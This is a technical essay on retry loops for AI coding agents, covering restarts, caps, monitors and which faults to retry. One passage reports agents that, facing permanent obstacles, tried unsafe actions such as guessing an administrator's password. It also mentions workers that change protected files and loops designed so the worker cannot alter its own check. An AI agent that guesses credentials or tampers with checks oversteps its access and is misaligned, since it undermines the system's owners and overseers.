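We can separate the two causes by taking the tasks that are still unsolved after some number of failures and attempting each one twice more, once from a clean start and once with the failures in context. Suppose the overall success rate on attempt n is 2.4/(n + 3), and we do this after two failures. The runs with the failures in context succeed 40% of the time under either explanation. The clean runs succeed 60% of the time if the context caused the fall, and 40% if the mix of tasks did. With 200 unsolved tasks, the difference would be easy to see.

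If both causes contribute, the clean rate falls between the two values. The gap between the original 60% and the clean rate measures the effect of selection, and the gap between the clean rate and the continued rate measures the harm done by the history. Repeating the clean runs several times on every task also lets us estimate each task's own chance of success and use those estimates to calculate the curve that selection alone would produce.

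*Seq@K* (2026) collected similar data by testing 16 language models on seven benchmarks, both with independent attempts and with successive attempts that received feedback after each failure. The models' rankings often differed between the two methods. If earlier failures and feedback had no effect on later attempts, each model's two scores would agree, apart from chance. So earlier attempts and feedback do affect later ones, more for some models than for others. But feedback can help as well as harm, so the difference between the scores shows only the net effect.

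Cuadron and Gupta studied a related setting, in which an agent works through a list of requests and each request builds on the code left by the last. Agents failed more often right after a request they had got wrong without noticing. To separate the difficulty of the follow-up requests from the damage done by the earlier mistake, the researchers gave the same models the same follow-up requests again, starting from the human developers' correct code. The table gives the percentage of follow-up requests that failed.

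| Model | After verified work | After an unnoticed mistake | Same requests as after a mistake, from correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8 | 21.8 | 13.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3 | 28.5 | 13.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6 | 25.0 | 5.6 |

For Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, about 9 points of the increase remained when the model started from correct code, so the requests that follow a mistake seem to be harder than average. The rest came from the faulty code, although for Fable 5 that part could be due to chance. For Kimi K3, the faulty code explains the whole increase. Without the runs that started from correct code, all three increases would have seemed to come entirely from the faulty code.

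### Nineteen chains that no model completed

The benchmark in these experiments has 280 chains, each made of 20 consecutive requests from the history of a real software project. Ten models made eight independent attempts at every chain, always starting from the original code. An attempt succeeds if the final code passes every hidden test.

GPT-5.6 completed a chain in 45.2% of its attempts. If every chain had that same chance of success, the model would complete 99% of them within eight attempts, but it completed only 60.0%. After the first attempt, its success rate averaged about 4% per retry. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten models, completed 66.7% of chains per attempt and 83.9% within eight. The attempts shared no context or code, so the shortfall must come from differences between the chains.

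Much of the difficulty is common to all the models. All ten failed on the first attempt at 44 chains, whereas independent failures would have produced about 0.2 such chains. For 19 of those 44, every model failed all eight attempts.

The evidence doesn't show that these 19 chains are impossible. Eight failures by one model are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success chance as high as 31%. If we pool all 80 attempts at a chain, the average chance could still be as high as 3.7%, and at that chance an uncapped loop would need about 27 attempts on average to succeed.

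We also can't pool the 19 chains into 1,520 straight failures and conclude that their chance of success is below 0.2%. We picked these chains because they had failed every time, so their record makes them look harder than they are. If every model has a 1% chance of completing a chain, all 80 attempts at it will fail 45% of the time. Some of the 19 may be chains like this, and others may have no chance of success.

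The human developers' code passes every hidden test in these chains, so correct solutions exist. The models could still be unable to find them, for instance if a hidden test requires something the written request doesn't mention. Cuadron and Gupta tried to remove such cases by having three models check every request, but no human has reviewed the requests yet.

Their preparatory tests also show that repeated failures can be poor evidence that a request is unsolvable. Claude Opus 4.8 failed all eight attempts at thousands of candidate requests, and GPT-5.6 then solved 816 of those within eight attempts. Of the 4,404 distinct requests that entered the benchmark, 886 had gone unsolved in all 16 attempts by the two models. When the ten agents later attempted these requests in the chains, they passed them only 0.9 to 3.6 percentage points less often than requests that one of the two models had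 solved. Some of the agents were newer, and the researchers had rewritten some of the requests in between, so these weren't all repeated trials with the same chance of success. But giving up on those requests after 16 failures would usually have been a mistake.

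## Clean restarts, limited context and caps

A retry program can control what each attempt starts from and how many attempts it makes. A clean restart returns the success chance to its starting value, and a limit on the context stops the chance from falling further once the context is full. Either can turn a convergent sum of success chances into a divergent one. A cap on attempts leaves finitely many chances to add up, so the sum is always finite.

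### Restarting every few attempts

Suppose that every m-th attempt is a clean restart that succeeds with probability at least e, whatever has failed before it. The first km attempts then include k clean restarts. S_km is a product of km failure probabilities, of which k are at most 1 − e and the rest are at most 1, so

S_km ≤ (1 − e)^k

If e is positive, the bound (1 − e)^k tends to zero as k grows, so the loop ends with probability one. Each block of m attempts adds at least e to the sum. The expected number of attempts is at most m/e, because the same bound also holds for the next m − 1 survival probabilities, and m(1 + (1 − e) + (1 − e)² + ⋯) = m/e.

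The restarts can also become rarer over time. As in the adversary example, restarts at attempts 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on are enough for the loop to end with probability one, though it may take many attempts. The first 1,000 attempts include only ten restarts, so if e = 0.3, up to 0.7^10, or 2.8%, of runs could still be going after 1,000 attempts. The expected number of attempts is guaranteed to be finite only if e is above 1/2, the same threshold as for a client that doubles its delay after each failure. Restarts at attempts 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on are more frequent, with 31 in the first 1,000 attempts. The expected number of attempts is then finite for every positive e, and for e = 0.3 it is at most 19.

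In the earlier example, the agent's success chance halves with every 3,000 tokens that its failures add to the context. Its first three chances are 0.6, 0.476 and 0.378, so three attempts in a row fail with probability 0.4 × 0.524 × 0.622, or 13.0%. If the program restarts with a clean context after every third attempt, each block of three fails with the same probability, which leaves 1.7% of runs unsolved after six attempts and 0.2% after nine. If every attempt starts with a clean context, three in a row fail with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%.

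| Remedy | Sum of the chances | Unsolved after 10 attempts | Attempts needed to leave under 1% unsolved | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 3.5% | impossible | infinite |
| Restart after every third attempt | infinite | 0.09% | 7 | 1.85 |
| Restart after every attempt | infinite | 0.01% | 6 | 1.67 |
| Context of at most 10,000 tokens | infinite | 2.9% | 17 | 2.28 |
| Cap of ten attempts | 2.6 | 3.5% | impossible | 2.09 |

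The context limit also makes the sum diverge, but it helps far less than restarting. It holds the success chance at 0.15, whereas each restart returns it to 0.6. Unlike a restart, it keeps the agent's latest failures in the context. A program can also end the attempt when the context is nearly full, instead of deleting old text. Ye and colleagues did this in their repair experiment, where an attempt ended if the next request might exceed 96,000 bytes.

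### When restarts do not help

The bound requires e to be positive for the task at hand. In the example, every task is equally hard, so a clean attempt always succeeds with probability 0.6. When tasks vary in difficulty, a restart restores each task's own initial chance of success, which is zero if the model can't solve it. Even the model that gained most from restarts in Adnan and Kuhn's debugging tests failed to solve 29 of 164 problems after six attempts.

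A restart can also be less clean than it looks, because damaged files and the agent's own notes may survive it. Suppose each clean attempt succeeds with probability 0.6, but each failure has a 10% chance of damaging a file that the agent can't repair. Let u be the share of runs that never end. A run that never ends must fail its first attempt and then either damage the file or carry on undamaged and never end, so

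u = 0.4 × (0.1 + 0.9u)

and u is 6.25%. Restoring the files along with the prompt brings u down to zero.

Restarting too often discards useful feedback. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability 0.3 on its first attempt, 0.5 on its second, because the error message helps, and only 0.2 on its third, because the context has become confusing. Restarting after every attempt takes 3.3 attempts on average, compared with 2.6 when restarting after every second attempt and 2.8 after every third. If a task depends on a detail that appears only in the error message, the first attempt can't succeed, so a program that restarts after every attempt runs forever, while one that lets the agent retry with the error message before restarting may finish quickly.

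### Restarting an attempt that is still running

So far the program has restarted only after the check rejected an attempt. It can also abandon an attempt that is still running but seems unlikely to succeed. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, analysed when this helps. Suppose that an attempt would succeed with probability c if left alone, and that a fresh attempt with the remaining budget would succeed with probability r. A monitor raises an alarm on a share τ of the attempts that would fail and a share φ of those that would succeed, and each alarm triggers a restart. The chance of success then changes by

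(1 − c)τr − cφ(1 − r)

The first term counts failing attempts that the restart turns into successes, and the second counts successful attempts that it turns into failures. With c = 0.5, τ = 0.9 and φ = 0.1, the monitor is right 90% of the time. It raises the success rate by 35 percentage points if r = 0.8, but lowers it by 5 points if r = 0. A monitor that predicts failure very well can therefore still lower the success rate if fresh attempts fail on the same tasks as the original attempts.

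Jain and Vedam studied a rule for restarting a coding agent after a fixed number of model calls. They ran the agent 194 times on 19 issues from SymPy, an open-source algebra library, and tested its code after every action to record when each run first succeeded. The first 70 runs covered seven issues, with five runs per issue for each of two models and a limit of 30 calls per run. From these runs, they calculated what would have happened if the agent had restarted after 16 calls and used the remaining 14 for a fresh attempt.

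For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the restart raised the success rate from 82.9% to 85.1%. The whole gain came from one failed run on an issue the model had solved in its other four runs. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the same rule lowered the success rate from 68.6% to 26.3%, because that model worked more slowly. On four of the seven issues, none of its runs had succeeded within 16 calls.

The gain for Luna didn't carry over to new issues. Of 60 further runs, 35 succeeded by call 15, before the rule could act. The other 25 were on harder issues, and only one succeeded, at call 23. A restart at call 16 would have prevented that success. Over all 19 issues, the rule lowered Luna's success rate by 0.2 points. Jain and Vedam also compared restarting with continuing on each issue at several points in the run. With five runs per issue, they couldn't establish which was better in any of the 103 comparisons.

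A fixed cutoff can also remove the guarantee of termination. If a task always needs at least 20 calls and the program restarts after 16, every attempt fails and e is zero. A program can avoid this by increasing the cutoff, for example by doubling it after each restart. Every attempt after some point is then long enough, and if long attempts succeed with some fixed positive probability, the loop ends with probability one. But this guarantee doesn't help on a small budget. Jain and Vedam tried schedules that mix many short attempts with a few longer ones, a pattern that Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman proposed for randomised algorithms. With these schedules and 30 calls in total, DeepSeek V4 Flash would have solved nothing, because no attempt was long enough.

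Restarting after an attempt ends on its own is safer than interrupting it. Jain and Vedam gave Luna up to 60 calls on four hard issues, and 17 of 20 runs ended early because the model had sent three invalid tool requests in a row. Using the leftover calls for a fresh attempt would have raised the success rate from 5% to about 9%. Interrupting runs still in progress would not have raised it further.

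Another test on the same four issues discarded the conversation but kept the repository, including any wrong edits. Twenty runs followed the usual procedure. In another 20, after three invalid requests in a row, the program deleted the conversation and started a new one with the original issue and a short summary of which files had changed. Every run was limited to 60 calls. The program restarted the conversation in 18 of the second 20 runs, which stopped invalid requests from ending them. But none of the 20 runs in that group solved its issue, compared with one of the 20 ordinary runs, and the average cost was 56.7% higher, at about 5.9 cents instead of 3.8.

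This result is only weak evidence that damage in the files survives a new conversation. Runs that started from the original code also solved these issues only about once in 20 tries, so restoring the repository as well would probably have helped little. A test that separates the two causes would need issues that fresh runs solve fairly often.

### What a cap guarantees

A loop capped at N attempts fails in a share S_N of its runs. S_N never rises as N grows, so no cap can bring the failure rate below the limit of S_N. That limit is positive if the success chances have a convergent sum and no attempt is certain to succeed. For the agent with the growing context, it is 2.6%. Raising the agent's cap from 10 to 20 lowers its failure rate from 3.5% to 2.7%, and an even higher cap would lower it by less than 0.1 percentage points more. Keeping the cap at 10 and restarting after every third attempt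 lowers the rate to 0.09%. If the sum diverges, a high enough cap can bring the failure rate down to any target above zero, and the choice of cap depends on how much another success is worth, as in Huang's rule.

A capped loop can stop without succeeding, so the program should report that outcome separately from success. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a system that does this. Each loop has a worker, a check whose code the worker can't change, and a budget. The loop reports DONE only if the check has passed, and HALT if the budget runs out or progress stops. Three other outcomes cover runs that wait for human approval, runs that the system shuts down (for instance because the worker changed a protected file), and runs in which the check is inconclusive. The worker's claim to have finished never affects the outcome.

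A loop with a cap of m provably makes at most m attempts, by the same counting argument as for any capped loop. The proof assumes that each call to the worker and the check ends, so a model request that hangs forever can keep the loop from ending despite the cap, unless the request has its own time limit.

The harder case is a project of several steps in which a failure at a late step can send work back to an earlier one. The earlier step then gets its attempts back, so counting attempts no longer proves that the project stops. Bhardwaj and colleagues allow at most R such repair rounds for the whole project. Every attempt lowers the number of attempts left in the current round. A new round restores attempts, but it uses up one of the R rounds, and nothing restores those. If step v has a cap of m_v, the project makes at most

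(R + 1) × (sum of all m_v)

attempts. With four steps, five attempts each and two repair rounds, the limit is 60. If each step had its own repair limit, and each round restored that limit too, two steps could send work back to each other forever. The program also has to keep the count of rounds on disk, since a crash would erase a count held in memory. When the authors removed this safeguard in a test, the program never stopped.

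Neither proof establishes how often the work succeeds. While Bhardwaj and colleagues were preparing the paper, one of their loops used up all its attempts on every run because the agent process was returning empty output. The loop reported HALT each time, as the theorem predicts. A DONE result is also only as reliable as the check. After repairs, their checks rejected all 209 deliberately broken results in one test set but accepted 23.3% of the results with a new family of defects.

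Their system can also stop a loop early if several attempts in a row make no progress. One test measured progress by the number of records repaired, with a cap of ten attempts and a limit of three without progress. A worker that repaired nothing stopped after three attempts. If a check returns only pass or fail, every unsuccessful attempt counts as no progress, so the rule becomes a cap of three. A loop with a constant success chance of 0.3 would then stop without success in 34% of runs.

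*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* describes a loop in which one model writes an answer and another criticises it. The loop stops when two revisions in a row barely change the meaning, measured by comparing numerical representations of the drafts. The proof that the loop stops relies only on its cap. An earlier version of the project claimed that the drafts must converge to a fixed answer, but the author withdrew this claim because nothing supported it. The changes got smaller on average, but they shrank at every round in only about 5% of the runs.

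On 60 test questions, the rule used 38% fewer tokens than a fixed six rounds, with no detectable loss of quality. But stopping after the first draft saved 86% and scored at least as well, so the revisions may have added little. The rule would also stop a coding agent that keeps submitting nearly the same wrong patch. In a retry loop, such repetition may be a better reason for a clean restart than for giving up.

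### Loops without a cap

Hou and colleagues found their 68 unbounded agent loops by analysing source code without running it. Their tool, IAL-Scan, builds a graph of how model calls, tools and stored messages lead to one another, including links that an agent framework creates implicitly. It then looks for cycles that can repeat a costly step or keep adding text, and checks whether a limit applies to the whole cycle. An exit that depends on what the model writes doesn't count as a limit. This produced 340 candidates. A language model discarded those that seemed harmless, and two of the researchers reviewed the remaining 74.

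Seventeen of the 68 were retry loops. In one, a planner keeps requesting a plan from a model until the program can read the reply and accepts it, with no limit on the number of requests. A similar loop in an NVIDIA assistant adds the instruction "Respond with a real output." to the conversation whenever the model returns an empty answer, so each failure lengthens the context of the next attempt.

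The researchers call these failures *infinite agentic loops*, but the tool doesn't show that any of them runs forever. A loop with a constant success chance of 0.3 and no cap would meet their definition, although it ends with probability one. Whether the NVIDIA loop also ends with probability one depends on how the added messages affect the model, which nobody can determine from the code. A cap is sensible in either case, because a fault can reduce the success chance to zero without warning.

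When one retry loop runs inside another, their caps multiply. This happens when a developer adds a loop around OpenAI's own retries. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a harness (the program that runs an agent's model calls and tools) that can try a failing request 18 times, with three attempts in each of six rounds. The harness therefore also limits the total time and number of attempts for each failure.

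### Which failures to retry

Some failures go away if the program waits a moment, and others remain however often it tries. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds by deliberately breaking coding agents' working environment. In one experiment, Qwen3-Coder 30B tried to solve 102 software issues by editing files and running commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment. When a call failed with a connection error, the program tried up to twice more, after waits of one and two seconds. It repeated only harmless queries. If an edit had failed, it sent a simple test command instead, to avoid making the same edit twice.

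With the temporary fault, the sandbox rejected two calls and then worked again, and all 102 runs recovered. With the other fault, late sandbox loss, the sandbox disappeared for good after the agent had changed the source code. The program retried in 101 of those runs and used up both retries without success each time.

The researchers had built these outcomes into the faults. The success chances of the three tries were 0, 0 and 1 under the temporary fault and 0, 0 and 0 under the permanent one. If the temporary fault had lasted one more call, the automatic retries would have run out there too. Without automatic retries, the agent still recovered from all 102 temporary faults by trying again itself, so the feature did not improve recovery. The experiment does show that it is impossible to tell from the first two errors which fault has occurred, because they look the same in both cases.

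After the permanent fault, the agent should submit the saved patch and state that the tests could not run. Submitting is worthwhile because 43 of the 102 patches submitted in this condition were correct. The agent gave this kind of report in 91 runs with automatic retries and 77 without, although the difference could be due to chance.

In a larger experiment by Chen and colleagues, eight models faced permanent obstacles such as a read-only file system. In 98.6% of runs, the agent saw enough evidence to conclude that only outside help could solve the problem, after about 7.5 steps on average, but 33.5% of runs continued to the 80-step limit. In 3.8% of runs, the agent tried something unsafe after seeing the evidence, such as guessing an administrator's password. Adding a tool for requesting human help reduced the share of runs that reached a limit to 6.6%. But it also led the agent to ask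 for help in ten runs during a temporary sandbox fault, when one more retry would have been enough to get past it, and all ten runs ended with an empty patch.

If a program retries all faults alike, its chances of success on successive retries form a convergent sum. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) uses a test in which temporary faults, such as a locked database, clear with probability 0.5 on each retry, while permanent ones, such as a denied permission, never clear. If half of all faults are permanent, the retries have the same chances of success as in the earlier loop, where the first failure leaves either a good context or a hopeless one. Half of these retry loops never end, and after three failed retries the chance that the fault is temporary is 1 in 9.

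The error message often identifies the kind of fault at once. A program that reads it can retry when a database is locked, which takes two retries on average, and use another tool or report the problem when permission is denied. The harness in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* never retries bad requests or failed logins. If a provider asks it to wait more than about a minute, it treats this as a usage limit and doesn't retry.

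When the message doesn't settle the matter, it can help to ask who can fix the fault. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the example of a check that stops because it can't read a file. Another attempt may correct the file if the agent wrote it, but not if it contains the check's own reference data, which the agent may not edit. The error is the same in both cases, so their system consults a list, written before the run, of files the agent may not change. Before they adopted this rule, 24 of their checks reported the agent's broken or empty files as faults in the check itself, which ended runs that another attempt might have saved.
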